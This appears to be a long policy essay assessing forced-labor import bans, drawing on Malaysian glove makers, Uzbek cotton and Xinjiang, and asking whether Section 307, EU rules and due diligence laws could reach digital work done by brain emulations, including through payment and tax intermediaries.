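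The larger reward is much less certain. USTR's fact sheet calls the United States the only country that has adopted and effectively enforces a ban, so by its account no trading partner has passed the test. To pass, a government would need investigators and reliable records of where goods come from. It would also have to turn away cheap materials that its own manufacturers want, and risk threats like those China made to companies that avoided Xinjiang.

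A second set of tariffs could remove the reward for many countries. In November 2026 USTR proposed tariffs on 14 economies for producing more than the market can absorb, according to Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026). USTR would subtract the forced-labor tariff from the new one. Indonesia's proposed rate is 18 percent, so its exporters would pay 10 percent for forced labor and 8 percent for overcapacity. If Indonesia enforced its ban well enough to escape the forced-labor tariff, the overcapacity tariff would rise to 18 percent, leaving the total unchanged. Torres Trade Law's *Proposed Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026) lists the same deduction for Vietnam, whose total could be 35 percent with or without a ban. The proposal is not final, and a country could still save money on goods that only the forced-labor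 tariff covers.

Canada and Mexico adopted import bans to get a trade agreement but had little reason to enforce them, and according to USTR they still do not enforce them effectively. USTR has an interest in that conclusion because it justifies the tariffs, so independent counts of inspections and refused shipments would be better evidence. The newest bans are too recent to judge.

A state that bought enough of other countries' exports could probably get some of them to pass laws quickly against accepting work done by mistreated emulations. To get those laws enforced, it would have to define adequate enforcement in advance and drop its entire penalty for countries that achieved it. For example, it could require them to inspect a random sample of sellers each year and publish the results. It would also have to avoid reimposing the penalty under another name.

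## Do import bans improve the treatment of workers?

Import bans have pushed some companies to repay their workers and change how they recruit them. There is much less evidence that a ban can stop a government from forcing people to work. In *Effectiveness of forced labour import bans*, Gonzalez De Aguinaga (2025) reviewed the public evidence on bans in force by the end of 2024 and found it too limited and mixed for a firm answer. Most of that evidence concerns the United States, because nobody else had enforced a ban widely.

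A factory owner usually uses forced labor to save money, so losing a large market can make the abuse cost more than it saves. A government may also want to control the people it coerces, and might then continue despite losing sales.

### How Malaysian glove makers came to repay their workers

Malaysia supplies most of the medical gloves that Britain's National Health Service uses, according to *Forced labor in Malaysian medical glove industry worsens* (2021). The country's factories employ many migrants from Nepal and Bangladesh, most of whom used to pay an agent to get the job. Borrowing to pay the agent could push them into debt bondage.

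In September 2019 CBP issued an order against WRP Asia Pacific, which had shipped $79.5 million of gloves to the United States the previous year, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The US is taking action on forced labour*. CBP lifted the order in March 2020, when the pandemic was making gloves scarce. WRP did not announce a plan to repay recruitment fees until July. Free Malaysia Today's *Glovemaker WRP to reimburse recruitment fee paid by workers* (2020) put the cost at about $5 million. Nearly 1,600 workers would each get between RM4,547 and RM16,054 (very roughly $1,100 to $3,800) in installments over 30 months. CBP had thus given up its main leverage before any of them could have received the full amount.

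The order against Top Glove, the world's largest maker of medical gloves, came on July 15, 2020. Two years earlier, The Guardian had reported excessive overtime, confiscated passports and withheld wages at the company. A social audit still gave its factory an "A" eight months before the order. Kotecha (2024) reports in *How Import Bans Affect Access to Remedy for Individuals* that a review after the order cut the grade to "D" because the audit report lacked evidence for its conclusions.

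Top Glove hired Impactt, a British consultancy, to look for signs of forced labor, propose corrections and check progress every quarter. Top Glove first offered to repay workers up to RM50 million in recruitment expenses and later raised the sum to RM136 million, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Malaysian firm to reimburse Nepali ex-workers their recruitment expenses* (2021). By April 2021 it had repaid $36.3 million to 12,676 current and former workers, or about $2,900 each, according to the US Department of Labor's *Example in Action*.

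Impactt reported that by January 2021 it could no longer find systemic signs of forced labor. Two months later, CBP still replaced its order with a Finding, which requires stronger evidence. CBP does not publish detailed reasons for these decisions, so it is unclear whether the agency distrusted the consultant or was acting on older information. CBP let the gloves back in on September 9, 2021, fourteen months after the original order. US Customs and Border Protection (2021) cited the repayments and better living conditions at the factories.

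Competitors that were not under an import ban also began repaying their workers' recruitment fees. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Malaysian rubber glove makers pay migrant workers for recruitment fees* names Hartalega, Kossan and YTY. Hartalega began its payments in November 2020 and had paid RM41 million by June 2021, according to European Rubber Journal's *Hartalega completes remediation of migrant labourers* (2021).

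By January 2022, the United States had banned imports from seven Malaysian companies in two years, according to The Diplomat's *Malaysian Glove Maker Vows Reforms Following US Import Ban* (2022). One of them, the glove maker Supermax, promised to meet International Labour Organization (ILO) standards and let several sets of auditors check its compliance. By mid-2023, the United States was lifting its restrictions on the industry in stages, according to Free Malaysia Today's *ILO recommends changes to rubber glove industry working practices* (2023).

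According to Kotecha, Malaysian glove and palm oil companies committed to repay a total of $115.4 million to nearly 82,000 migrant workers in response to actual or threatened import bans. That is an average of about $1,400 per worker if the companies paid it all.

### What glove workers reported five years later

*Responsible recruitment in the Malaysian medical gloves industry* (Brown, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) compared a 2020–21 survey of 1,491 workers with a 2025–26 survey of 83 workers.

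| Reported by glove workers | 2020–21 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid recruitment fees | 92% | 3% |
| Took out loans for recruitment | 43% | 3% |
| Recruiter kept their passport | 57% | 5% |
| Felt unable to leave the job | 47% | 14% |
| Had only one day off a month | 31% | 0% |
| Average working day | 12.0 hours | 10.3 hours |
| Faced threats or intimidation at work | 7% | 20% |
| Had low or inconsistent confidence in raising concerns | 18% | 61% |

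The fall in fees is too large to be explained by the small sample. Three percent of 83 workers is two or three people, and even if the true share were several times higher, it would still be far below 92 percent. Workers who had paid fees before the change also told the researchers that they had got all their money back, including interest on their loans. Some described "fake zero-cost" recruitment, in which an agent claims to charge nothing but collects fees anyway.

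The last two rows of the table are worrying. One Bangladeshi worker said his employer had not kept his name secret when he complained. Another said his company used to have a hotline, but now workers could only go to the personnel department. CBP had lifted the Finding on Top Glove two months after the company's independent helpline closed. A company has a strong reason to listen to complaints while it is under a ban, and much less reason once the ban is lifted.

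The improvements are also limited to the factories that make the gloves. The researchers surveyed twelve workers at suppliers of ceramic glove molds. All twelve had paid recruitment fees, on average $3,851, and recruiters had kept documents from each of them. Brown and colleagues think this is probably because buyers had mostly pressured the glove makers.

Two of the study's six authors work for Impactt, which Top Glove had paid to guide and verify its reforms. This is a reason for caution about the positive findings, though the study also reports negative ones.

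### How much of the change came from the bans?

Both Top Glove and Hartalega say they stopped charging new recruits in early 2019, months before CBP's first order against a glove maker. If so, the orders can't explain that decision. They better explain the repayments to existing workers, which began after the order against Top Glove and were also made by companies that feared they might be next.

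The surveys can't isolate the effect of the bans either. The first one ran from August 2020 to April 2021, according to *Forced Labour in the Malaysian Medical Gloves Supply Chain* (2021), so it began after the orders against WRP and Top Glove. It also took place during the pandemic surge in demand, when exploitation had got worse. Working hours would probably have improved somewhat once demand fell, even without the bans. The surveys also had no comparison group, such as workers in a similar Malaysian industry that sold little to the United States.

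Brown and colleagues think companies changed mainly because of outside pressure from buyers, campaigners and import bans. They doubt the change will last without that pressure. Hospitals and their suppliers ask that workers not be charged recruitment fees, but they rarely pay more for gloves that meet this condition. One recruitment agent reportedly lost half his business after he stopped charging workers.

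Medical suppliers were also buying more gloves from China, according to an earlier report by members of the same team (Brown et al., 2024), which suggested that the focus on labor rights in Malaysia may have been one cause. Reforms at a Malaysian factory don't help its workers if its orders go to a Chinese factory that nobody has investigated.

### Palm oil, and companies that paid workers nothing

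The palm oil company FGV took far longer to satisfy CBP, whose order against it lasted from September 2020 to January 2026. Most of that time passed before FGV petitioned to have the order lifted. It petitioned in June 2024 and sent further information in February 2025, according to The Star's *FGV awaits US CBP's response on efforts to lift WRO* (2025). CBP lifted the order eleven months later.

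Kotecha found that by February 2023 FGV had improved its policies and its workers' housing, but found no clear evidence that individual workers had received any remedy. Sime Darby Plantation, a rival that came under a similar order three months after FGV, had repaid recruitment fees and set up a board committee to oversee its reforms, and its ban was lifted in February 2023. The two companies are in the same industry and country and faced the same agency, so much of the difference probably comes from their managers' choices.

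A company can satisfy CBP without paying anything to workers who have already suffered. In Kotecha's nine case studies, CBP lifted two bans after concluding that the companies had not used forced labor at all. Of the other seven cases:

- two led companies to repay recruitment fees
- four led to changes in policy or conditions, with no clear evidence of remedies for individuals
- one, tobacco from Malawi, led to no change that the researchers could confirm

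In at least three of the seven, workers' accounts did not match what the companies claimed to have done for them. CBP lifted the Malawi ban for two tobacco companies in 2020 after evaluating their compliance programs, but tobacco workers told the researchers they had received nothing.

If anything, this sample should make bans look more effective than they are, because Kotecha mostly picked cases in which a company had tried to get a ban lifted. The sample leaves out companies that sold their goods elsewhere instead. But the count also leaves out changes to the law. Malaysia created a new criminal offense of forced labor after the orders against its companies. After CBP barred the catch of the fishing vessel *Da Wang*, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, and the government raised the minimum wage for crews on distant-water boats by $100 a month.

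### Uzbek cotton: a boycott and a new president

For years the government of Uzbekistan forced people to pick cotton. More than a million children and adults, including students and medical staff, had to do so every year, according to the Cotton Campaign, a coalition of businesses and rights groups quoted by VOA. The coalition organized a boycott, which began in 2009 according to VOA and in 2011 according to AKIpress' *ILO welcomes lifting of Cotton Campaign boycott of Uzbekistan* (2022). Eventually 331 brands and retailers pledged not to buy Uzbek cotton.

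This was a private boycott. No import ban singled out Uzbek cotton, so the case shows at most what losing customers can do.

The boycott ended in March 2022, after the Uzbek Forum for Human Rights found no systematic, government-imposed forced labor in the 2021 harvest. The Forum, run by Uzbek activists, had sent monitors to the fields for more than a decade and had never before reached that finding. The ILO, which had monitored the harvest since 2015, reached the same conclusion.

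The timing suggests the boycott alone was not enough. Forced labor continued through the boycott's first years and fell only after Shavkat Mirziyoyev became president in 2016. His government abolished the cotton quotas by 2020, according to Global Voices' *Is this the end of forced labor for Uzbekistan's cotton industry?* (2024). Local officials then no longer had targets to fill with conscripted pickers. The World Bank's *Weaving a New Future in Uzbekistan's Cotton Sector* (2025) describes the Bank's role, which included training officials, employers and workers and helping to open the cotton industry to the market.

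The boycott's main effect may have been to give a government that already wanted foreign trade a reason to address forced labor in cotton early. The government could also be fairly sure that ending forced labor would end the boycott, because independent monitors would decide whether it had ended. A joint statement by the Cotton Campaign and the government credited both, but it does little to show how much each contributed.

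The Forum still found individual cases of forced labor in 2021, and its head, Umida Niyazova, warned in Eurasianet's *Uzbekistan* that the situation remained "complex and risky." Gonzalez De Aguinaga found that cases had continued since, partly because the state still controls the harvest and farmers have little freedom to organize or bargain.

### Turkmenistan and Xinjiang

Neighboring Turkmenistan, where the state also makes people pick cotton, faced a legal ban. In May 2018 CBP ordered its officers to detain all goods containing Turkmen cotton. Gonzalez De Aguinaga credits Section 307, among other factors, with influencing a reduction in state-imposed forced labor there. That is a weaker result than Uzbekistan's, even though the pressure had the force of law. Two countries are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the difference fits the view that a government's own plans matter more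 than whether its customers leave voluntarily or by order.

A threatened ban may also have influenced the Thai government. Campaigners petitioned CBP to bar imports of fishing nets from two Thai companies, citing evidence that prisoners had been forced to make them. The government committed to stop using prison labor to make nets, and CBP never issued an order. Kotecha takes this as a sign that a petition against private companies can sometimes affect state-imposed forced labor. Making nets was presumably a minor activity for Thai prisons, so the government gave up little by promising to end it.

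The effect in Xinjiang is much harder to judge. Gonzalez De Aguinaga found no evidence that the Uyghur Act or Section 307 had reduced state-imposed forced labor there. In August 2025, more than three years after the Act's presumption took effect, the Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region's *Submission to the Strengthening the Modern Slavery Act 2018 (Cth) Consultation* (2025) still described forced labor in the region as pervasive. The coalition campaigns for stronger laws, so it has no incentive to understate the problem. But nobody can survey workers in Xinjiang as researchers surveyed glove workers in Malaysia, so either a deterioration or a modest improvement could go undetected.

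American imports of Chinese cotton clothing fell after the Act, and some of Xinjiang's manufacturers lost income. These changes show that the Act hurt businesses, but not whether a Uyghur woman whom the state had sent to a textile mill could now go home, or whether officials moved her to another factory.

Gonzalez De Aguinaga suggests that the Act may have had so little effect on forced labor because China uses such labor for "ethnopolitical goals." If the purpose of the labor programs is to watch and assimilate a minority, officials may accept the loss of exports. Uzbekistan's government, by contrast, wanted the cotton, and once it found it could harvest the crop with paid pickers, it had little reason to keep conscripting people.

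### When pressure makes things worse

The best-known example of trade pressure harming the workers it was meant to protect comes from Bangladesh. In 1992 Senator Tom Harkin introduced a bill to bar American imports of goods made by children under 15. Congress never passed it, but Bangladeshi garment makers, afraid of losing their main market, dismissed their child workers. UNICEF's *The State of the World's Children 1997* put the number dismissed at about 50,000. Researchers traced some of the children and found them in more dangerous or worse-paid work, including stone crushing and prostitution.

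UNICEF's account shows that employers could satisfy foreign customers without doing anything for the workers. Researchers traced only some of the children who lost their jobs, so the account doesn't show what happened to the typical child. In 1995 the garment makers' association signed an agreement with UNICEF and the ILO to move the remaining children into schools and pay them a monthly stipend. The stipend replaced some of their families' lost wages, which the American bill would not have done.

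A ban can even increase child labor, as the economist Kaushik Basu showed with a simple model in *Child labor and the law* (2005). A family might need $10 a week from a child who earns $1 an hour. If employers risk a fine for hiring children, they will offer less, say 80 cents. The child then has to work 12.5 hours instead of ten to earn the same amount. The argument depends on weak enforcement, since if employers could not evade the ban, the child would have no job. It also assumes the family is too poor to accept a smaller income.

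Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li (2020), in *Perverse Consequences of Well-Intentioned Regulation*, tested this idea on India's 1986 law against child labor, which banned children under 14 from certain jobs. They compared children of the same age whose siblings were either under 14 or just old enough to escape the ban. After the law passed, child wages fell relative to adult wages. Children with an underage sibling became more likely to work than the others, as Basu's model predicts if families need to replace the sibling's lost earnings.

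That was a domestic law, but trade can affect family incomes in the same way. Edmonds and Pavcnik (2005), in *The effect of trade liberalization on child labor*, followed Vietnamese households through the 1990s, as Vietnam opened its rice exports and the price of rice rose. Child labor fell most where the price rose most, and the higher price could account for almost half of the decline in rural areas. Higher export earnings let families take their children out of work, so a ban that cut those earnings could have the opposite effect.

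Doepke and Zilibotti (2010), in *Do international labor standards contribute to the persistence of the child-labor problem?*, argue that foreign boycotts can weaken domestic political support for child labor laws. Adult workers often support these laws because children compete with them for jobs. If a boycott moves children from export factories to family farms, the adults in the factories no longer face that competition and have less reason to push for a national law. This result is theoretical, and in the model it depends on where the children go.

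It is unclear how far this applies to forced labor. An adult who is free to take a bad job may be worse off without it. Someone held in a job by threats might gain from losing it, although a migrant who still owes money to a recruiter could end up unemployed and in debt. Kotecha found no substantial job losses or wage cuts among workers in the nine case studies. But glove makers were selling everything they could produce during the pandemic, and the bans on two smaller companies, in India and Brazil, ended before the feared layoffs happened. A long ban on a struggling company could be much worse for workers. Gonzalez De Aguinaga also notes allegations that the glove bans harmed workers.

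An emulation would be in more danger than a dismissed garment worker, because an owner who lost the customers for its work might delete it to save on hardware. A government that banned the work of mistreated emulations would need to provide for those left without customers, as the schools and stipends did for some children in Bangladesh. It could, for example, pay to keep them running somewhere safe, but it might not be able to get them out of the lax jurisdiction.

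### Where bans have helped

The clearest successes involve companies that, unlike factories in Xinjiang, could stop the abuse themselves. Top Glove's managers could repay workers' fees and hire through different agents without anyone's permission. They could also afford to, because the pandemic had greatly increased glove sales. A small supplier with thin margins might go out of business before it could repay its workers.

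A company also needs a reason to care about the market that bans its goods. WRP sold tens of millions of dollars' worth of gloves to Americans each year, and Bangladeshi garment makers dismissed thousands of children over a bill that never became law. The Bangladeshi case shows that companies that rely heavily on one market respond quickly, but not necessarily well. How much a company must depend on the market is unclear. Kotecha found that some bans had no visible effect on turnover or profit, especially at larger companies, and several of those companies still made changes. They may have feared for their reputations or expected other countries to impose bans too.

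Finally, the company must know what would get the ban lifted. Glove makers knew they had to find everyone who had paid a fee and give the money back. The time it takes to lift a ban can still vary widely under the same formal test, as it did for FGV and Sime Darby. In Malawi the test was set too low, and exporters regained access to the American market while workers said they had received nothing.

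CBP could make the test more useful by asking workers whether they had received their money, and asking again a year after lifting the ban. It has already accepted evidence from outside a company. In 2022 it lifted an order on the Indian clothing maker Natchi Apparels after 40 days, relying on interviews with workers and inspection reports from unions and civil society groups.

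## Would these laws cover digital work done by emulations?

As they stand, these laws would mostly not cover digital work done by emulations. The American import ban covers physical goods, so it would probably not apply to bookkeeping that an emulation did abroad and its owner sent over the internet. European due diligence laws also cover services, so a large bank that bought the bookkeeping might have to look into how its supplier produced it. But all these laws protect people, and no legislature has had to decide whether an emulation is a person.

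### Does "goods" include a file?

Section 307 bars "goods, wares, articles, and merchandise" made with forced labor. *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain* (Johnston, 2025) argues that these words imply physical objects, and that the Uyghur Act, which covers "goods", has the same limit. The paper examines whether supply-chain laws apply to companies that sell AI services, which reach customers the same way an emulation's work would.

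The closest court ruling concerns another part of the same Tariff Act. Section 337 lets the International Trade Commission, a federal agency, block imports of "articles" that infringe American patents. The case involved ClearCorrect, which made clear plastic aligners that straighten teeth. ClearCorrect scanned a model of each patient's teeth in the United States and sent the scan to an affiliate in Pakistan, which worked out the positions through which the teeth should move and sent back a digital model of each position. ClearCorrect then 3D-printed the models in the United States and molded the aligners on them. A competitor complained that this infringed its patents, and the Commission ordered ClearCorrect to stop importing the digital models.

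The Federal Circuit overturned that order two to one in *ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. International Trade Commission* (2015). Relying largely on dictionaries from the period, the majority held that "articles" means "material things". It also pointed to the Act's remedies, since customs officers can turn an article away at a port or seize it but can't do either to a transmission.

The decision is not binding on the meaning of Section 307, but it would carry a lot of weight because the same court hears appeals in customs cases. The majority also read "goods" and "merchandise" as physical. That leaves only "wares", which Johnston finds is no broader in ordinary use, although one less common dictionary sense includes services.

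The best argument that these laws would cover digital work is a customs ruling. U.S. Customs' *Internet; Importation; General Note 16(b), HTSUS; Software modules and products* (1998) found that software sent to the United States over the internet was an importation of merchandise, even though such transmissions are exempt from duty. The dissenting judge in the aligner case, *ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. ITC*, cited this ruling, but another Federal Circuit opinion in the case dismissed it as irrelevant because customs officials do not decide which articles infringe patents. That objection would not apply to Section 307, because customs officials do decide which goods violate it. The argument about remedies would still apply, since CBP enforces Section 307 by detaining and seizing physical goods.

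The dissenting judge also objected that the result was arbitrary, because the Commission could still block the same data if it arrived on a disc. An emulation's owner could easily exploit this by emailing a set of accounts that CBP might be able to detain if it arrived on a thumb drive.

Later law has not supported a broader reading. Fues and Garg (2026) advise in *AI and Section 337 Investigations* that the Commission still generally lacks authority over AI software and training data sent electronically. In 2024 the Supreme Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so CBP could not easily extend the law to digital work by announcing a wider definition.

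The EU's Forced Labour Regulation could more easily cover digital work. It bans products, which it defines broadly as items that can be valued in money and traded. A set of accounts prepared by an emulation might qualify. Answering a bank's phones probably would not, because there would be no item to ban. The remedies again suggest that legislators had physical goods in mind, since companies must recycle barred products or make them unusable.

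### The laws that cover services

The German supply chain act covers all of a company's products and services, and every step "necessary" to provide them, in Germany or abroad. The EU Directive, in the 2024 text that Johnston analyzes, covers suppliers' activities "related to the production of goods or the provision of services", explicitly including design and development. French courts have also applied their country's law to services, in the La Poste judgment, which was partly about a postal company's subcontractors.

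Because these laws regulate buyers, they could affect a seller that has no presence in Europe. Johnston gives the example of the German insurer Allianz, whose employees use a customized version of ChatGPT. He thinks a court would probably find the tool "necessary" to Allianz's services, because the company says it makes staff much more productive. That reading seems generous, since an insurer can sell policies without a chatbot. An emulation that kept all of a bank's accounts would be a clearer case, because a bank can't operate without accounts.

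Norway's Transparency Act, in force since 2022, reaches much smaller buyers than the German or EU rules do. A company qualifies as large if it meets two of three conditions:

- sales above NOK 70 million (very roughly $7 million)
- a balance sheet above NOK 35 million
- an average of 50 full-time employees

Anyone can write to such a company to ask for information, and the company must provide it. But a foreign seller falls under the Norwegian act only if it has a taxable presence in Norway, such as an office. Johnston concluded that Google and Microsoft met this condition and that OpenAI and Anthropic apparently did not. The owner of a data center in a lax jurisdiction could also stay outside the act by having no taxable presence in Norway, although the act would still cover its larger Norwegian customers.

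Sales to private individuals are a bigger gap, because a household that hired an emulated tutor would have no duty to check anything. Johnston thinks AI companies are unlikely to give up business customers to avoid scrutiny, because they would lose too much revenue. An emulation's owner might lose less by doing so if the emulation worked as a tutor or companion, since households buy those services directly.

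### Data labeling, where the workers are human

Some human workers already do digital work for buyers abroad. Data labelers, for example, sort and tag the text and images that companies use to train AI models. Johnston cites several cases, including the criticism OpenAI drew in 2023 over workers in Kenya who processed violent and disturbing text for less than $2 an hour. Thomson Reuters describes 2022 research by the Distributed AI Research Institute that identified labor abuses among data labelers.

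Low pay and distressing work are not forced labor in themselves. But suppose a data-labeling company locks its staff in, takes their passports, and sends the finished labels to California as a file. The workers are people and their labor is forced, so the only doubt under Section 307 is whether a file counts as goods. If the reasoning in the aligner case applies, it does not, and CBP cannot block the file under that law.

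The ban therefore already leaves out human workers who do digital work, such as data labelers. This may matter politically, because a legislature could extend the ban to digital work to protect them, long before anyone built an emulation. Legislators would then only need to add emulations to the list of workers it protects.

Software trained on labeled data can also be part of a physical product. Volkswagen has built ChatGPT into some of its cars, and Johnston thinks the German act may require Volkswagen to report on the AI's supply chain. A car is plainly merchandise under Section 307. If forced workers had labeled the data used to train its software, CBP would have to decide whether those workers had helped produce the car.

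### A chip designed by emulations

Emulated designers would raise the same problem more clearly. Suppose emulations in a lax jurisdiction design a computer chip because their owner will punish them if they refuse. The owner sends the design to a factory in Taiwan, where the staff are well paid and free to leave, and the factory ships the finished chips to the United States. Assume for now that emulations count as persons. Are the chips "produced, or manufactured wholly or in part" by forced labor?

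There is a reasonable argument that chips designed by forced labor are "produced" in part by that labor. Nobody could make the chip without the design, and the statute sets no minimum contribution. "Produced" presumably adds something to "manufactured", since courts try to give every word some effect. Elsewhere, customs law also treats design as contributing to the value of goods. When a buyer supplies a foreign manufacturer with certain kinds of help, free or at a reduced price, CBP adds the value of this "assist" to the price used to calculate duty. CBP's *Internal Advice Request 14/93; assists; design and development; tools, dies, and molds* considered how this rule applied to software a manufacturer had copied onto memory chips.

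The importer has good replies. The rule on assists is part of the law on valuing goods, and Section 307 contains nothing like it. In the aligner case, the Federal Circuit repeated a warning from an earlier patent decision that Congress should decide whether to cover "the product of intellectual processes rather than manufacturing processes". The court in that earlier case had conceded that "produced" might be broader than "made", but found no sign that the word covered information.

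CBP's argument also has no clear limit. If an emulation's work designing the chip counts, then so could scheduling the factory's deliveries or answering its email, which also help to get the chip made. A court could count only work that determines what the product is, which would include the design and exclude the email. But the statute doesn't make that distinction, so the court would have to invent it, and the importer would probably win.

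The importer's case would be even easier if the owner sent the design to a factory in Arizona. Only a file would enter the country, as in the aligner case, and Section 307 applies only to goods made abroad. The factory's location would matter less under the EU Directive, because a company covered by it has to consider who designed its products as well as who made them.

The table compares the laws on the assumption that emulations count as persons.

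| Law | What it covers | Accounts sent as a file | Imported chip designed by emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 307 and the Uyghur Act | Goods | Probably not covered | Arguable, but probably not covered |
| EU Forced Labour Regulation | Products | Unclear | Arguable |
| EU due diligence Directive | Goods and services, including design | Covered if the buyer is large enough | Covered if the buyer is large enough |
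| German supply chain act | Products and services | Covered if necessary to a large buyer's business | Covered if necessary to a large buyer's business |
| Norwegian Transparency Act | Goods and services | Covered for most sizable buyers | Covered for most sizable buyers |

### Is an emulation a "person"?

Section 307 and the EU Regulation both define forced labor as work exacted from a "person". Lawyers also use that word for corporations, so a legal person does not need a body. But a court or legislature would have to extend the term to emulations, while Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed statutes that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence.

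The legislators were presumably not thinking of copied brains. A court might decide that any mind running as software is artificial intelligence, or it might exclude emulations because their minds came from human beings. State statutes don't control the meaning of a federal one, but these suggest that a customs official who wanted to treat emulations as persons could expect opposition.

Due diligence laws have the same difficulty because they protect human rights. An emulation could argue that it remembers a human life and has a human mind. A company might answer that the human being was the person who was scanned, and that the program is a supplier's equipment.

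The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) argues that most people would not see emulations as human, so their legal systems would not either. He may be right about attitudes at the start, but his argument does not rule out an import ban. In the section of the US Code right after Section 307, Congress bars imports of dog and cat fur without making dogs or cats legal persons. It could protect emulations in the same way, by naming them in an import ban.

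### Would a worker who never refuses count as forced?

Even if the law named emulations, it would protect only those whose work is forced. Caplan thinks a large majority of emulations would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality". Part of his reasoning, quoted in Hanson's *Caplan Debate Status*, is that humans will at first control which brains they copy and the circumstances in which the copies wake up. He expects them to choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve an employer without complaint. In *Robin's Turing Test*, Caplan adds that docile slaves are more profitable because their owner need not spend resources torturing and frightening them. Slave owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers" for the same reason.

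Hanson disagrees, and points out in *The Future of Slavery* that control over a person's pain, actions and income are separate property rights, and that a slave is someone over whom another person holds all three. After reviewing research on historical slavery, he still found no rationale for the claim that all emulations would be full slaves, let alone that they would be too docile to have human personalities. Caplan replied that this overstated his position, which was about most emulations, not all. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some of the history in the review was wrong, but he said he had no idea what an "em" was, so his criticism does little to settle the argument about emulations.

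The two economists also disagree about how much docility matters. Hanson, in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, thinks it makes little difference to most of his book on emulations. Caplan says that if owners copied the most robot-like people and treated them as slaves, at least 90 percent of the book's details would be wrong. Caplan's argument seems strongest for routine work in the early years. An owner who wanted a good lawyer or engineer might prefer someone who would object when a client was about to make a mistake.

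If docile emulations became common, the legal definition of forced labor would not cover many of them. It requires the "menace of any penalty", and an owner who copies someone who never refuses work might never need to threaten the copies. Work done without such a threat would fall outside the definition even if the owner kept all the income.

An unspoken threat might still count as coercion if the emulation knows its owner would delete it for refusing to work. If the emulation could stop working and keep running somewhere else, its work looks voluntary, even if it is very eager to please.

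Copying makes other cases harder. An owner might torture one emulation until it obeys, then make a million copies of it. Nobody threatens the copies, but each one remembers the torture and has reason to fear more, which a court could fairly call a menace.

Suppose the owner starts a thousand different emulations, deletes every one that objects to the work, and copies the one that doesn't. He tells the copies nothing about the others, so as far as they know they have volunteered, and no threat influences them. The deleted emulations suffered the penalty but did none of the work he sells. On a literal reading, this is not forced labor, even though the owner got an obedient workforce by deleting every emulation that refused.

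Some lawyers describe forced labor more broadly. Steptoe, for instance, includes work extracted through fraud. That would help the copies if their owner had lied to the person he scanned about what they would do, but not if he had told the truth to someone who would agree to anything.

### The words a legislature would have to change

For the American ban to cover emulated work reliably, Congress would have to change Section 307 in at least four places.

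| Present wording | What it probably leaves out | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| "Goods, wares, articles, and merchandise" | Work sent over a network | Add services and digital products, however the seller delivers them |
| "Mined, produced, or manufactured" | Design and other intellectual work | Add "designed" and "performed", and say which contributions count |
| "Any person" | Emulations | Add emulations of human brains, whether or not they are legal persons |
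| "Menace of any penalty" | Workers chosen or altered so that they never refuse | Count deletion as a penalty, and ban work obtained by deleting or altering those who refuse |

Johnston recommends the first kind of change for due diligence laws, which he thinks should cover both goods and services. He would also base coverage on how much business a company does in the country, without requiring a physical presence there. He suggests $10 million in revenue or 100,000 users in the country as reasonable thresholds. A seller of emulated work could then come under the law without opening an office there. Some legislatures have deliberately limited their laws to goods. California's 2010 law on disclosing efforts against slavery covers only "tangible goods", although the state already had many technology companies that sold services.

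The fourth change would be the hardest to draft. If Congress banned the work of every emulation that never refuses, it would also shut out copies of people who love their jobs. An owner could get around a ban limited to work obtained by explicit threats by copying a very obedient person. Congress could instead make owners show that their emulations can refuse, and that some have done so without being punished or deleted. An owner with a million copies and no refusals would then have to explain why none had refused.

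## Where could a state block digital work from abroad?

Even if a legislature extended its import ban to digital work, customs officers could not enforce it, because work sent over the internet does not pass through a port. The government would have to act on someone within its jurisdiction who is involved in the sale. This could be the business that buys the work, the bank or card network that handles the payment, the network operator, the app store or the cloud company that rents out the computers.

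If the buyer is a large company, the state can best enforce a ban there, because a regulator can reach the company's contracts, records and money. Households are too numerous to inspect, so the state would have to rely mainly on controlling payments and app stores, and more of the banned work would get through.

### Payments and the American ban on foreign gambling sites

Since 2006 the United States has tried to keep out foreign gambling websites by cutting off their payments. That year's Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act makes it a crime for a gambling business to knowingly accept card payments, transfers or checks for bets that other federal or state laws prohibit. It does not punish the gambler. From June 2010, regulations required banks, card networks and money-transfer firms to have reasonable procedures for blocking these payments.

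Card payments are the easiest to block because each merchant has a code for its type of business, and a bank can refuse any payment with the gambling code. The bank sees the merchant's name, country and code, and the amount, but not what the customer received, so it depends on the merchant or the merchant's own bank to give the right code.

PartyGaming, then a leading poker company, stopped taking American players as soon as the law passed, but several rivals stayed. In April 2011 federal prosecutors charged the founders of three of them, including PokerStars. The prosecutors alleged that the sites had disguised deposits as payments to online shops for jewelry, golf balls and other goods, and had persuaded a few struggling banks to process the money. PokerStars left the American market and in 2012 agreed to a $731 million settlement, part of which reimbursed the customers of another site.

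The law drove out companies with a stock market listing or a reputation to protect, and prosecutors later removed some of the largest that remained. Other offshore sites still take American bets, often in cryptocurrency, which no card network has to approve. Banks also blocked legal payments. After New Jersey legalized online gambling in 2013, many kept refusing card payments to the licensed sites.

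Emulated work would be harder than gambling to block through banks, because gambling has its own merchant code, while a bank couldn't tell bookkeeping by emulations from any other bookkeeping. The government would have to give banks a list of barred sellers, like the Entity List that customs officers use. American regulators considered a list of illegal gambling businesses and decided against it, partly because such businesses can easily change their names and accounts.

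### How the EU taxes digital services from abroad

The European Union has had more success getting foreign sellers to pay tax. Since July 2003, companies outside the EU have had to charge value-added tax (VAT), a sales tax, when they sell electronic services such as downloads to European consumers. A seller can register with one member state, which passes the money on to the countries where the customers live. Sellers determine where a customer lives from evidence such as the billing address, the bank's country and the location of the internet connection.

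In 2015 the EU opened a similar one-stop system to sellers based in its own member states. According to the European Commission, the system collected about €3 billion in VAT that year. That total includes VAT on sales between member states, so it overstates what companies outside the EU paid.

The EU collects much of the tax through intermediaries. Its rules generally treat an app store as the seller of the apps it offers, so the store owes the VAT and the regulator does not have to find each developer. Finance ministers have agreed on a similar rule for physical goods. From July 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders agree on tighter VAT rules*, online platforms outside the EU will owe the VAT on all goods they sell into it.

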